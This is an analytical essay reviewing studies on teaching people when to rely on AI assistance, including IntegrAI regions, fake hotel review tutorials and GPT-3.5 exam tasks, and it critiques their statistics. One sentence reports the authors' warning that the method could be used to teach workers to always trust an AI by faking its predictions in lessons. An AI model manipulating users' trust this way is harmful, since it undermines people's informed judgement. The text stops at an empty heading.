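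A second simulation used small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the AI was right on 90.5% of them. The simulated expert was perfect on six of the ten kinds and guessed at random on the other four. Accuracy started at 91.0% under the expert's habit and reached 96.3% after four greedily chosen lessons, compared with 97.9% for the oracle. Evenly spread examples raised accuracy to 94.6% after four lessons and 96.5% after 14, level with the greedy choice. This suggests that careful selection helps most when a tutorial has to be very short. But it is easy to write lessons for an expert whose ability follows the categories so neatly.

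Another option is to have a second model, rather than the person, assign each case to the person or the AI. One such method reached 97.1% on the photographs, slightly better than teaching. Mozannar and colleagues still prefer teaching because in some settings the law or accountability rules forbid leaving the final decision to a machine, and because a person may know things about a case that are unavailable to any model.

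They also warn that someone could use the same method to teach a worker any habit, including always trusting the AI, by faking the AI's predictions in the lessons.

When they tested people, they chose nine examples without knowing the participants' habits or errors. A person's error rate hardly mattered in that trial, although the table suggests that this lack of knowledge should have ruined the lessons. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so participants couldn't lose by using it where it was right or gain by using it where it was wrong.

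### IntegrAI and the gain from a region

Only half of the people in that trial drew the intended lesson from the examples. That led Mozannar and colleagues to build IntegrAI (2023), which finds regions of similar cases and also writes the lesson for each one. They modeled the learner from data instead of guesses. For the road photographs with traffic lights, 25 people judged images without the AI and then with it. The researchers recorded the answers people gave alone and whether they pressed a "Use AI" button when they could. They used the resulting data on 400 images to train models that estimate, for the rest of the collection, what people would answer alone and whether they would use the AI. The estimates describe an average participant, so someone with unusually good eyesight would get the same lessons as everyone else.

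IntegrAI scores a region $N$ by the mistakes that a new rule would prevent there:

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\text{loss on case } i \text{ under the old habit} - \text{loss on case } i \text{ under the new rule}\right]$$

Take a region of 20 cases where the person, working alone, errs on 8 and the AI errs on 2, and where the new rule is "use the AI". The gain depends on what the person was doing before:

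| Habit in this region | Mistakes before | Mistakes under the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Uses the AI on a random half of the cases | 5 on average | 2 | 3 |
| Always uses the AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The AI is far better than the person in all three rows, but a lesson does not help someone who already relies on the AI. Likewise, a list of all the AI's errors would include many that users already catch.

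Besides bringing some minimum gain, each region must contain neither too few nor too many of the cases, since a lesson about a handful of images is a waste of time and a lesson about nearly all of them teaches little. In one set of tests the limits were 1% and 50% of the data, or between 70 and 3,500 training images for the road photographs. A share $\alpha$ of the region's cases must also call for the same decision.

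Mozannar and colleagues count a case as calling for the AI only if the person is wrong and the AI is right. If both are right, it counts as a case for ignoring the AI. Suppose that in the 20-case region the person errs on eight cases and the AI on two others. Then 8 cases call for using the AI and 12 for ignoring it. The region would fail a requirement of 80% agreement, although the rule "use the AI" could cut mistakes from eight to two. If cases where both are right counted in the AI's favour, agreement would be 18 out of 20. In the tests of team error, they avoided the problem by setting the required agreement, $\alpha$, to zero.

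The system searches for regions in an embedding space. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, so that nearby images are likely to fit the same description. A region is everything within some distance of a centre. Unlike in the 2021 algorithm, the centre needn't be an actual case, and the system also learns how much each dimension should count towards the distance. The AI's output is one of the coordinates, so a region can consist of, say, night scenes where the AI reports no traffic light.

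A sharp boundary is hard to optimise because moving it slightly usually changes nothing, but sometimes moves a whole case in or out. IntegrAI softens the boundary so that cases near it count partly, and it turns the size and agreement requirements into penalties. It searches once for a region with the rule "use the AI" and once for a region with the rule "ignore the AI", and keeps the better result. It then adds that region to the rules and looks for the next one, counting only gains that the existing rules don't already provide. If a case falls into several regions, the learner follows the majority of their rules. Outside all regions, the learner keeps their old habit.

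### Do the regions reduce errors, and are they the right ones?

Mozannar and colleagues tested the regions without human learners by computing the error rate a team would have on new cases if it followed ten rules perfectly. They compared IntegrAI with their own 2021 algorithm and with two methods for finding groups of cases where a model fails. The two methods are k-means, which divides the data into clusters, and Domino, which looks for clusters of errors in an embedding space.

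| Task | IntegrAI | Domino | k-means | 2021 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in blurred photographs | 17.8% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 45.3% | 48.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Sentiment of short texts | 20.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 22.6% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.8% |

IntegrAI is ahead by about one point on the traffic-light task. On the other tasks, it ties with at least one simpler method or is very slightly behind. In three of the four tasks, the person was simulated by a random number generator that was right on 80%, 70% or 50% of cases, with no pattern to its errors. Only the sentiment task, where IntegrAI has no advantage, used judgments by real annotators.

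The system is supposed to find where people and AI have different strengths, but a person who errs at random has no strengths to find. Three of the four tests could therefore only measure how well a method locates the AI's weak spots. The old habit in these tests was random too. Alone, the simulated driver would have erred 20% of the time, so following IntegrAI's ten rules perfectly prevented about 2 mistakes in 100.

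Mozannar and colleagues also planted regions and checked whether the system would find them, because a lower error rate doesn't show that the regions it finds match anything real. They gave the AI and the person four regions each, based on labels in the data such as "clear weather" or "night". Accuracy was 95% in the good regions, 60% in the bad ones and 75% everywhere else. They scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of cases, whether the discovered grouping and the true one agree on whether the two belong together. A perfect match scores 1, and a random grouping scores 0 on average.

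IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the road photographs, 0.07 on the everyday photographs and 0.17 on the exam questions. The best rival scored 0.05, 0.04 and 0.11. Mozannar and colleagues correctly report that their method mostly beats the others, but no method recovered the planted regions well, and IntegrAI was barely better than chance on the road photographs. IntegrAI led on all three tasks on a second index (0.24, 0.43 and 0.53), but that index doesn't correct for chance agreement and is harder to interpret.

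Part of the problem may be that a property like "clear weather" doesn't form a compact ball in the embedding space, where a sunny street can be closer to a similar street in the rain than to a sunny motorway. The best score was on the exam questions, where the planted regions were school subjects, which probably do cluster. Whatever the reason, a set of rules can do well on average error without showing the learner where the AI fails.

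### Turning a region into a sentence

A region is a centre, a radius and a set of weights, which learners cannot use, so IntegrAI has a large language model describe it in words. Once each image has a caption, the system gives the language model 15 random captions from inside the region and 5 from outside, and prompts it for a short summary that fits the captions from inside but not those from outside.

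The system then checks the draft by placing the description in the embedding space and finding the outside case most similar to it and the inside case least similar to it. These are the two cases where the description is most likely to mislead. The system adds them to the captions and asks for a new description, and it can repeat this several times.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a region of empty highways at night. The first draft mentions highways, night and various kinds of weather but not the lack of traffic, which the captions omit because they list only what is in the picture. The check then finds a city street at night with many cars, which is outside the region but close to the description. After two revisions, the description says that the highway is uncongested.

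They tested the descriptions on 73 sets of photographs. Each set showed a particular object, such as an apple, and a good description would simply name it. On a similarity scale where 100 is a perfect match, the descriptions scored 65 when the language model saw only examples from inside the set, 67 when it also saw examples from outside, and 68 after ten revisions. An earlier method called SEAL scored 44. Each score has an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points. Most of the improvement over SEAL was therefore present without outside examples. Outside examples can still help with a particular set, as when the system described the apple photographs as "fruit" without them and "apple" with them.

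Describing what a set of traffic scenes has in common is much harder than naming an apple. One of the system's ten descriptions of the road photographs was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit nearly any photograph taken from a car. Several others are almost as broad, though one singles out highways at night in clear weather. Mozannar and colleagues used an early version of the prompt for these descriptions and say that it worked slightly worse. The system described the exam questions better, for example as questions on psychology and neuroscience, probably because it had the subject names.

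### What a simulated learner takes for granted

In the road simulation, the computer uses coordinates to determine whether a photograph belongs to a region, and the simulated driver then follows the rule. A real driver has only the sentence describing the region to go on. If that sentence fits every photograph, the driver can't tell when to apply the rule and may well still make the 2 mistakes in 100 that it was supposed to prevent.

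The 2021 simulations have a milder version of the same problem. Their simulated learners judge similarity with the same measure that the algorithm used to choose the lessons, whereas people choose their own. Someone who sees the AI fail on a question about plants may blame the topic, the length of the passage, or the need to compare two things. The simulations included learners who misjudge how widely a lesson applies, but none who generalize from it using a different measure of similarity.

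The simulated learners also never forget, and each one consults all 30 lessons in its memory on every case. Mozannar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people recall only a few past cases when they decide, and other work on machine teaching has modelled a learner who forgets. Mozannar and colleagues also cite a review suggesting that people learn easy categories by forming rules and hard ones by remembering examples. If so, the nearest-neighbour model describes some learners and tasks better than others, and a written guideline might be the better lesson when the AI's failures follow a simple pattern.

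Lastly, the simulated person never gets better at the task. That may be reasonable for a radiologist with twenty years of practice, but for someone learning to spot fake hotel reviews, improvement may be most of what a tutorial offers. The simulation can't measure that benefit.

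## Randomised comparisons of guidelines and examples for spotting fake reviews

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with the hotel reviews to test whether tutorials make people better at spotting fake ones. Each experiment had 480 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and they registered their hypotheses in advance. Before the experiments, they watched 16 people use early versions of the tutorials.

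### Sixteen people thinking aloud

The 16 participants were engineering graduate students, mostly in computer science. Each took one of four tutorials and then judged 20 reviews, giving a reason aloud before every answer. The tutorials were the page of guidelines, ten examples chosen by SP-LIME, ten chosen by spaced repetition, and the guidelines plus the spaced-repetition examples.

One of the six guidelines is about things outside the hotel, and another is about concrete detail. According to the other four, fake reviews use stronger emotional language, more verbs, more superlatives such as "cleanest", and more phrases like "what a lovely day".

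All eight people who had seen the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them. One cited two rules by number and added "if I remembered them correctly". The four who had seen only the guidelines all said there were too many to remember, and participants wanted the list on screen while they judged the reviews.

Of the 12 people who had seen examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Some worked out a general idea by themselves. One participant called a review deceptive because it said nothing specific, which is close to the guideline about concrete detail. Another decided that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines, a theory that came from neither the guidelines nor the highlights.

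The study had four people per tutorial, too few to show which tutorial was best, but it does show how each one can fail. People who learned rules had trouble remembering them all, while people who learned from examples often remembered the words but no reason they could apply to a new review.

After this study, Lai and colleagues changed the design so that learners had to label each example themselves before they saw the answer and the explanation. They also added questions to check that people had understood the task, because some participants had thought that an AI wrote the fake reviews.

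### Five tutorials and no help at the test

Experiment 1 randomly assigned each person to one of five tutorials or to no training, with 80 people in each group. The tutorials were the four from the think-aloud study plus one with ten randomly chosen examples. All the explanations came from the linear model. Everyone then judged 20 reviews that the model had not been trained on, without seeing highlights or predictions. The experiment paid $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer.

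People scored about 60% after the tutorials, and all five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group. However, only the group given random examples and the group given guidelines did significantly better than the untrained group, and no tutorial group did significantly better than another. Lai and colleagues used Tukey's test, which requires stronger evidence for each difference because it accounts for all 15 pairs of the six groups.

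| Tutorial | p-value against no training | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random examples | 0.007 | 6.0 |
| Guidelines | 0.018 | 5.5 |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | 0.10 | 4.5 |

The gains in the last column are estimated from the p-values, on the assumption that scores within each group differed only by luck on the 20 reviews each person judged. People probably also differed in ability, in which case all three gains were somewhat larger.

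The researchers expected examples to beat guidelines, selected examples to beat random ones, spaced repetition to beat SP-LIME, and the combined tutorial to beat all the others. The data supported none of these predictions.

Learners' opinions of the tutorials did not match their scores. In an exit survey, 73.8% of the 400 people who had a tutorial called it helpful, including 90% of those who had the combined tutorial. People rated the random examples significantly less useful than either the guidelines or the combined tutorial, although the random examples had the largest estimated gain. The gains are too close together to show that random examples were the best, but anyone who chose a tutorial by asking users would have picked the combined one without good evidence that it taught more. The same survey asked people to guess how many reviews they had judged correctly, so they probably rated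 the tutorial without knowing their score.

### How large a difference the experiment could detect

Lai and colleagues conclude that the tutorials are "similarly effective". Their experiment was too small to establish that.

Someone who is right 60% of the time will not get exactly 12 out of 20 on every test. The standard deviation of their score, from luck alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.110$$

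or 11 percentage points. Averaging over 80 people brings this down to 1.2 points for a group, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{20 \times 80}} \approx 0.048$$

So the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points if it compared only one pair of groups. With Tukey's correction for 15 pairs, the difference would have to be about 6.4 points. Differences in ability between participants would raise both figures.

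The most successful tutorial was only about 6 points better than no training, so even if one tutorial had taught people twice as much as another, say 6 points against 3, the experiment would most likely not have detected the difference. Even without the correction, the 95% interval for the difference between the guidelines and the random examples runs from about 4 points in favour of the examples to about 3 in favour of the guidelines. The data are consistent both with equally effective tutorials and with differences that would matter to a designer. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 470 people per group.

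Likewise, the guidelines did significantly better than no training and the spaced-repetition examples did not, but this difference in statistical significance doesn't show that the guidelines were better than the examples.

### What the groups learned besides rules or cases

The guideline and example tutorials differed in content as well as format, so even a larger experiment with them would not have settled whether guidelines teach better than examples. The guidelines cover verbs, superlatives and emotional language, categories that a learner would struggle to infer from ten highlighted words per review. The examples highlighted words such as "that" and "very", which no guideline mentions. To test the format alone, a researcher would have to teach the same content in both formats.

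The guidelines and examples also differed in the time and materials they required. Learners could leave the guidelines after 30 seconds, whereas the ten examples took at least 100 seconds of enforced viewing plus the time to read ten reviews. If the two are about equally good, the guidelines are the better use of a learner's time. But the guidelines relied on three published studies of fake reviews, and most tasks have no such studies. Examples require only a model and labelled data.

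Each example also combined practice, the true answer and the model's explanation. No group got ten reviews with answers but without highlights, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the highlights taught anything. Participants may have learned from the answers alone. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick out the AI-written text in a series of pairs. Some learned the answer after every pair and others only at the end. Those with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. If people in the hotel tutorials also learned mainly from practice with answers, any ten reviews would have worked as well, which would explain why careful selection didn't help.

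Dropout may have biased the results in favour of the tutorials. Lai and colleagues kept only people who finished, and disqualified anyone who failed the check questions, which varied by group. An impatient worker had more reason to quit in a group that had to read ten examples first than in the group that went straight to the test. The people left in the tutorial groups may therefore have been slightly more careful to begin with.

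It is also unclear whether the guidelines helped people catch fake reviews or recognise genuine ones, because accuracy on a mixed set of reviews combines the two. In *I Told You So!*, a lie-detection study using short statements about people's own lives, participants who knew more about valid verbal cues were modestly better at recognising true statements but no better at recognising lies. The researchers expect limited improvement from training that only teaches cues.

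In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, telling observers to look for detail made them worse at spotting a lie. Only 23% of observers with this instruction correctly identified the deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those without it. Observers did rate the truthful account as more detailed overall, but people looking for detail can find some in a lie, and observers with the instruction found the interviewee more believable. The hotel guideline about concrete language could fail in the same way when a fake review contains plenty of invented detail. However, one interviewee may be unusual, and hotel reviews differ from interviews.

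### Adding the model's mistakes to the lesson

None of the ten examples showed the model making a mistake. Lai and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gains, and recommend that tutorials show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried this on the same hotel reviews with 234 people. All participants could open the 2020 guidelines during the test, and all answered each review alone before they saw the AI's advice and highlights. Some groups also did a "debugging" exercise with eight reviews, where the AI was wrong on four. These participants could recolour highlights they thought were misleading, and had to say whether the AI's answer was correct. The screen then showed the right answer and the highlights they had not corrected. For example, the AI had marked "Monaco" as deceptive when it should have been neutral.

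The exercise was supposed to help people follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. He and colleagues found no such improvement. People relied on the AI less and underestimated how well it performed. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's mistakes early may have put people off.

The proportion of mistakes probably matters too. The exercise showed BERT, a neural network from 2018, misjudging half of the eight reviews. In the 2020 study, a BERT model trained on the same collection was wrong on only about one review in eleven. Learners who took the eight reviews as typical would reasonably conclude that the AI was poor, while ten correct examples could make it look better than it is. A designer could include mistakes and tell learners how common they are, but He and colleagues deliberately studied a setting where users don't know the AI's accuracy.

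### Help during the test

Even after a tutorial, people were far below the linear model's 86.3%. Lai and colleagues suspected that the patterns were too hard to remember, so in Experiment 2 they gave people help during the test. All 480 participants took the combined tutorial first. The six groups then saw different amounts of help with each review:

| Help during the test | Compared with no help |
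|---|---|
| None | – |
| Unsigned highlights | No significant difference (p = 0.67) |
| Signed highlights | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | Better (p < 0.001) |
| The same, with a button to show the guidelines | Better (p < 0.001) |
| The same, with a statement that the model is about 86% accurate | Better (p < 0.001) |

Signed highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. The group with all the help scored highest, but none of the additions to signed highlights made a significant difference. Differences below about 6 points would again have been hard to detect. Lai and colleagues think the tutorial's main benefit is that people can do well with highlights alone and make up their own minds without seeing the model's answer.

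That conclusion is doubtful, because signed highlights nearly reveal the model's prediction. In the review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green. A linear model adds up its word weights, so a reader who counts the colours and allows for their darkness can usually tell what the model predicts. That reader would be following the model just as if they had seen the label. The results for unsigned highlights fit this explanation. Those highlights also marked important words, and people had just had a tutorial on such words, but without the colours the highlights had no detectable benefit.

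Experiment 2 also has no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the tutorial contributed to the 70%. Lai and Tan had found similar accuracy among people who did only three practice reviews, when those people saw the predicted label. But their highlights were unsigned, so nobody had yet tested signed highlights without a tutorial.

With signed highlights, 26 of 320 participants (8.1%) beat the model on their own set of 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 (0.4%) in Experiment 1. Lai and colleagues found this encouraging, but it is weak evidence that anyone had learned to correct the model, because with only 20 reviews each, the 26 may have been lucky. If a person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 86.3% of the time make their mistakes independently, the person will score higher in about 7% of such tests. At 72% accuracy, the figure is about 9%.

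People also agreed with the model's correct predictions more often than with its wrong ones, but this would have happened even if they had ignored the model. For example, someone who ignores the model and is right on 60% of reviews, regardless of whether the model is right, will agree with 60% of its correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones.

### A linear model and BERT as teachers

Experiment 3 added the missing untrained groups. All 480 people saw highlights but no predicted label during the test, and half of them first studied ten examples chosen by spaced repetition. The highlights came from the linear model's weights, BERT's attention values, or LIME applied to BERT. Attention values are numbers inside the network that indicate how much it draws on each word. They are never negative, so the highlights based on them were unsigned, while the other two kinds were signed. The examples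 in each tutorial used the same kind of highlights as the test.

Training improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlights ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$). The reported effect size corresponds to an average gain of at least about 5 points, by the same kind of reconstruction as before. This is about as large as the gains in Experiment 1, but the evidence is much stronger because the comparison is between two groups of 240 people. It is the study's best evidence that tutorials help, and it shows that they can do so even when people already have coloured highlights to follow. But the untrained groups had no practice reviews, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practising with answers.

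The source of the highlights made an even larger difference. People did best with highlights from the linear model, then with LIME highlights for BERT, and worst with highlights from BERT's attention weights, even though BERT was the more accurate classifier (90.9% correct against 86.3%). Significantly more people found the tutorial useful for the linear model (85%) than for either BERT version.

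Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models make better tutorials and explanations. The evidence is clear for explanations shown during the task, at least for these highlights, but less clear for tutorials. People who learned from BERT's highlights also had to use BERT's highlights in the test, and those were less helpful to untrained people as well. If the linear model's highlights make better tutorials, training should raise scores more with them than with BERT's. The researchers report the effects of training and highlight source separately, which doesn't show whether this happened. Giving everyone the same test after different tutorials would also help.

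*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to this by showing highlights during training and removing them for the test. Its 173 participants, about 25 per group, also worked with hotel reviews, but they guessed whether a model would call a review genuine or fake instead of judging that themselves. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, and during training they could see its confidence change as they typed.

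Highlights didn't reliably help people guess the model's output, whichever model they came from. In the editing task, people who had trained with the linear model's weights reduced that model's confidence by 8.9 points on test reviews, compared with 5.9 for people who had trained without explanations, a borderline significant difference. For BERT, people who had trained with LIME highlights reduced its confidence by 6.1 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had trained without explanations.

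The most effective explanations of BERT came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate it. People who saw this model's highlights and lists of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 14.9 points for people who saw only the highlights. This supports the idea that explanations from a simple model can teach people more about a complicated model than explanations from the complicated model itself. It also suggests that adding a general list to individual cases helps, although people here were learning to fool a model, and a list of words is much cruder than a guideline that explains them.

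### Instructions and examples for spotting AI-written text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared rules and examples on a related task. Mechanical Turk workers each read five passages of one kind (stories, news articles or recipes) and judged whether a person or GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had written each one.

One group of workers first read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group practised on three passages and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each. A third group saw the same explanations but practised on pairs, each with one text written by a person and one by a machine. About 390 people received each kind of training.

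| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% |
| Three examples | 55% |
| Three pairs of examples | 53% |

Only the single examples did significantly better than no training, and the difference was not significant within any one kind of text. The untrained workers came from an earlier round of the study, so this comparison is not fully randomised. The gap of about 3 points between examples and instructions is roughly twice its standard error, which is not convincing with six pairs of conditions to compare.

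The 5-point gain from examples is close to what the hotel tutorials achieved. The written instructions did less well here, possibly because workers could skip them. Clark and colleagues call them the easiest of the three trainings to ignore, whereas the hotel guidelines stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. The instructions may also have been less useful because they drew on earlier research and comments in a pilot study, while the hotel guidelines came from measured differences between genuine and fake reviews.

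The examples had a clearer effect on what people paid attention to. In samples of workers' explanations, 25% of the reasons given without training concerned the content of a text, rather than its form or what machines can do, compared with 50% after the examples. This shift to better evidence improved workers' accuracy only slightly.

### Lessons that go out of date

The linear model and BERT were reasonable choices in 2020, but both are old technology now. The fake reviews are even older, and human workers wrote all of them. Someone who wants fake reviews today can have a language model write them, and there is no particular reason to expect those reviews to contain the same clues, such as the name of the city or a mention of a husband. The guidelines would need new research before anyone used them on such reviews. Learners who practise on recent examples with known answers would at least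 be studying the kind of fake reviews written today.

Newer models might also help with the complaint that nobody explained why a word was deceptive. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study of fake reviews in which 166 people saw both word highlights and prose explanations written by a language model. Highlights, the main teaching material in 2020, were the baseline. A tutorial could use written explanations to tell learners why people who imagine a stay tend to mention Chicago. However, language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any highlighted word, so someone would have to check that the reasons are true.

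## Randomised trials of lessons on when to rely on the AI

The hotel tutorials mostly tried to make people better at the task itself. Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons on when to rely on the AI. In 2021, they used an AI they had designed to fail on certain topics, and learners worked out their own rules from examples. In 2023, they used two real models and gave learners ready-made rules alongside the examples.

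### An AI that fails by topic

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers for the first study and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting the answer in the text. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage, so workers could not always confirm an answer and had a reason to want help.

The researchers first looked at a real question-answering model, but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did badly. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as politics, and always wrong on others, such as plants and films. The correct rule for each topic was then either "the AI is good at this topic" or "the AI is bad at this topic", so they could check what learners had understood.

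The group with the full lessons worked through nine questions, each on a different topic. The lesson on plants had four steps:

1. The learner answers a question about plants or presses a button to let the AI answer it. The AI's answer is not visible beforehand.
2. The screen shows the correct answer and the AI's answer, which is wrong.
3. The learner sees two more questions, one that the same lesson covers and one just beyond its limits. Below them is a list of words typical of the topic, including "shrubs", "species" and "flower".
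4. The learner writes a rule. One participant wrote: "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants."

The test had 15 questions and gave no feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. Learners' own rules stayed on the screen next to each passage.

A second group had examples chosen by LIME's selection method, which the hotel tutorial also used. They solved nine questions and wrote rules, then read nine more examples, but they saw no contrasting questions or word lists. The third group took the test without lessons. Unlike the other two groups, they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

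### Why the overall scores are hard to compare

Each answer gets an F1 score, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer. Someone who selects "New York" when the answer is "New York City" gets 80 out of 100. The AI alone scored 46.7, or seven out of 15. Nobody measured how people would have scored without the AI.

| | Full lessons | LIME-chosen examples | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
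|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions handed to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |
| Score on those questions | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Minutes per question | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Each overall score has a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. The full lessons therefore did better than the LIME-chosen examples, by a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. They did no better than having no lessons.

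The comparison with the untaught group is not a fair test of the lessons, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer. People who see the answer can check it against the passage, which helps when the AI is wrong on more than half of the questions. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answer from the taught groups so that only the lessons could inform their choices, but they didn't include the control group this required, with no lessons and no visible answer. We can't tell from the tie whether the lessons did nothing or made up for the missing information.

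Their 2023 paper attributes a 5% improvement to the earlier lessons. That roughly matches the lesson group's lead over the LIME group, but its lead over people without lessons was only 0.6 points.

The scores on handed-over questions show more directly what people had learned about the AI. The group with full lessons handed over an average of 8.3 questions. The AI was right on 50.7% of these, so they gave it about 4.2 of the seven questions it could answer and 4.1 of the eight it could not, which is barely better than choosing at random. Someone who handed over the right seven and scored 60% on the other eight would have scored about 79% overall.

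Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the lessons taught people when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer to the AI. They base this on the score for people's own answers, which was 67.6 with lessons and 57.6 without. The two groups' different screens could also have produced this gap. Untaught people who worked out an answer and saw that the AI agreed could press the button instead of selecting the text. Their correct answer then counted as the AI's, so the questions scored as their own were disproportionately ones where they disagreed with it. The researchers use this habit of pressing the button to explain why the untaught group scored higher on questions it handed over.

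The LIME group couldn't see the AI's answers either, and it scored only 56.9 on the questions it answered itself, so the full lessons seem to have had some advantage. But people who had the full lessons were no better at avoiding the AI's weak topics. They handed the AI about 51% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 44% in the LIME group. They may have been better at judging which passages they could handle themselves.

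### The half who found the right rule

Mozannar and colleagues read the rules people had written, without looking at their test scores. In the group with full lessons, 25 of 50 people had stated the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.02$). The experiment can't show whether the difference came from the choice of examples, the contrasting questions or the word lists, because the groups differed in all three.

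Half is low given how much help learners had. The lesson screen included an instruction to describe the topic of the question and an example, "The AI is good at answering questions about politics". Even so, 14 people wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and another 11 wrote something irrelevant.

Some of the wrong rules were sensible. After seeing the AI fail on a question about two films, one person wrote, "The AI isn't good at comparing media release dates". That could well be true of a real model, and it was wrong here only because the researchers had made the AI fail on every question about films. A single example fits many possible rules, and the contrasting questions often weren't enough to rule out the wrong ones.

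People with the right rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group ($p < 0.01$). This fits the idea that the right rule improves decisions, but the rule was not randomly assigned. Those who found it may have been more careful readers, who would do better on this test with or without a rule.

The detailed scores suggest that this was a large part of the difference. Both halves handed the AI about the same number of questions it could answer. People with the right rules gave it about 0.7 fewer of those it could not, which helped a little. But they also scored 73.9 on the questions they answered themselves, compared with 60.6 for the others. That alone accounts for roughly two thirds of their lead, and a rule about the AI's weak topics doesn't tell anyone what the answer to a question is. (The topics they kept for themselves may have been easier, which would leave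 more of the credit with the rule.)

In the LIME group, people with the right rules scored 56.5 and the rest scored 52.0. Only 14 people had the right rules, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The people with the right rules also often failed to follow them. Even with the rules in front of them, they gave the AI almost half of the questions it got wrong. One reason may be that letting the AI answer saves reading the passage. Another is that new questions do not come with topic labels. For example, one test question asked which of two films came out first, and one of the films was about golf and based on a book. A learner with separate rules for films, sport and books has to decide which one applies.

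To find out what the right rule is worth, an experimenter would have to give it to some people and withhold it from others.

### Ready-made rules and a card for everyone

Mozannar and colleagues did give people the rules in 2023, using the regions and descriptions that IntegrAI produced. They tested these lessons on two tasks with workers on Prolific, another online marketplace. In one task, workers spotted traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the language model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 also explained each of its answers in one sentence.

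Everyone first practised the task alone and then read a human-AI card. The card describes what information the AI gets, what it produces, what data it learned from and what its training rewarded. It also gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and lists groups of cases on which the AI does unusually well or badly. The researchers based it on model cards, short documents that some developers publish about their models, and added the average accuracy of people.

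The researchers compared the AI's accuracy on each labelled kind of case with its overall accuracy, and kept the groups where the difference had $p \leq 0.05$. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and say that doing so might have eliminated many of the groups. Two of the six entries on the traffic-light card are within 3 points of the AI's 78% average: 75% in daytime or overcast weather, and 76% with few pedestrians.

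The exam card was more informative. It listed GPT-3.5's accuracy as 86% on psychology and sociology and 85% on management and marketing, but only 44% on moral scenarios, 43% on machine learning and 42% on global facts. GPT-3.5's average was 69%, compared with 50% for people.

People in the lesson groups then took one lesson per region, ten for the photographs and seven for the exam questions. After answering each case, they got feedback and the rule for its region, and could browse other cases from the same region. At the end, the system repeated every lesson they had answered wrongly.

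Everyone who used the AI in these trials had read the card, including the untaught groups. The difference between the untaught groups and the lesson groups therefore shows what the lessons added to the card, but not what effect the card had on its own.

Each traffic-light group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs per condition. Some people took part in two conditions in random order, such as working alone and working with the AI. The exam participants answered 15 questions per condition. The paper does not say that the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. If they recruited one group after another, small differences between groups could reflect who signed up.

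| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per case | Exam questions: accuracy | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – | 72.9% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| With the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
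| Lessons from a rival method | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 | – | – | – |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |

### What improved in the traffic-light task

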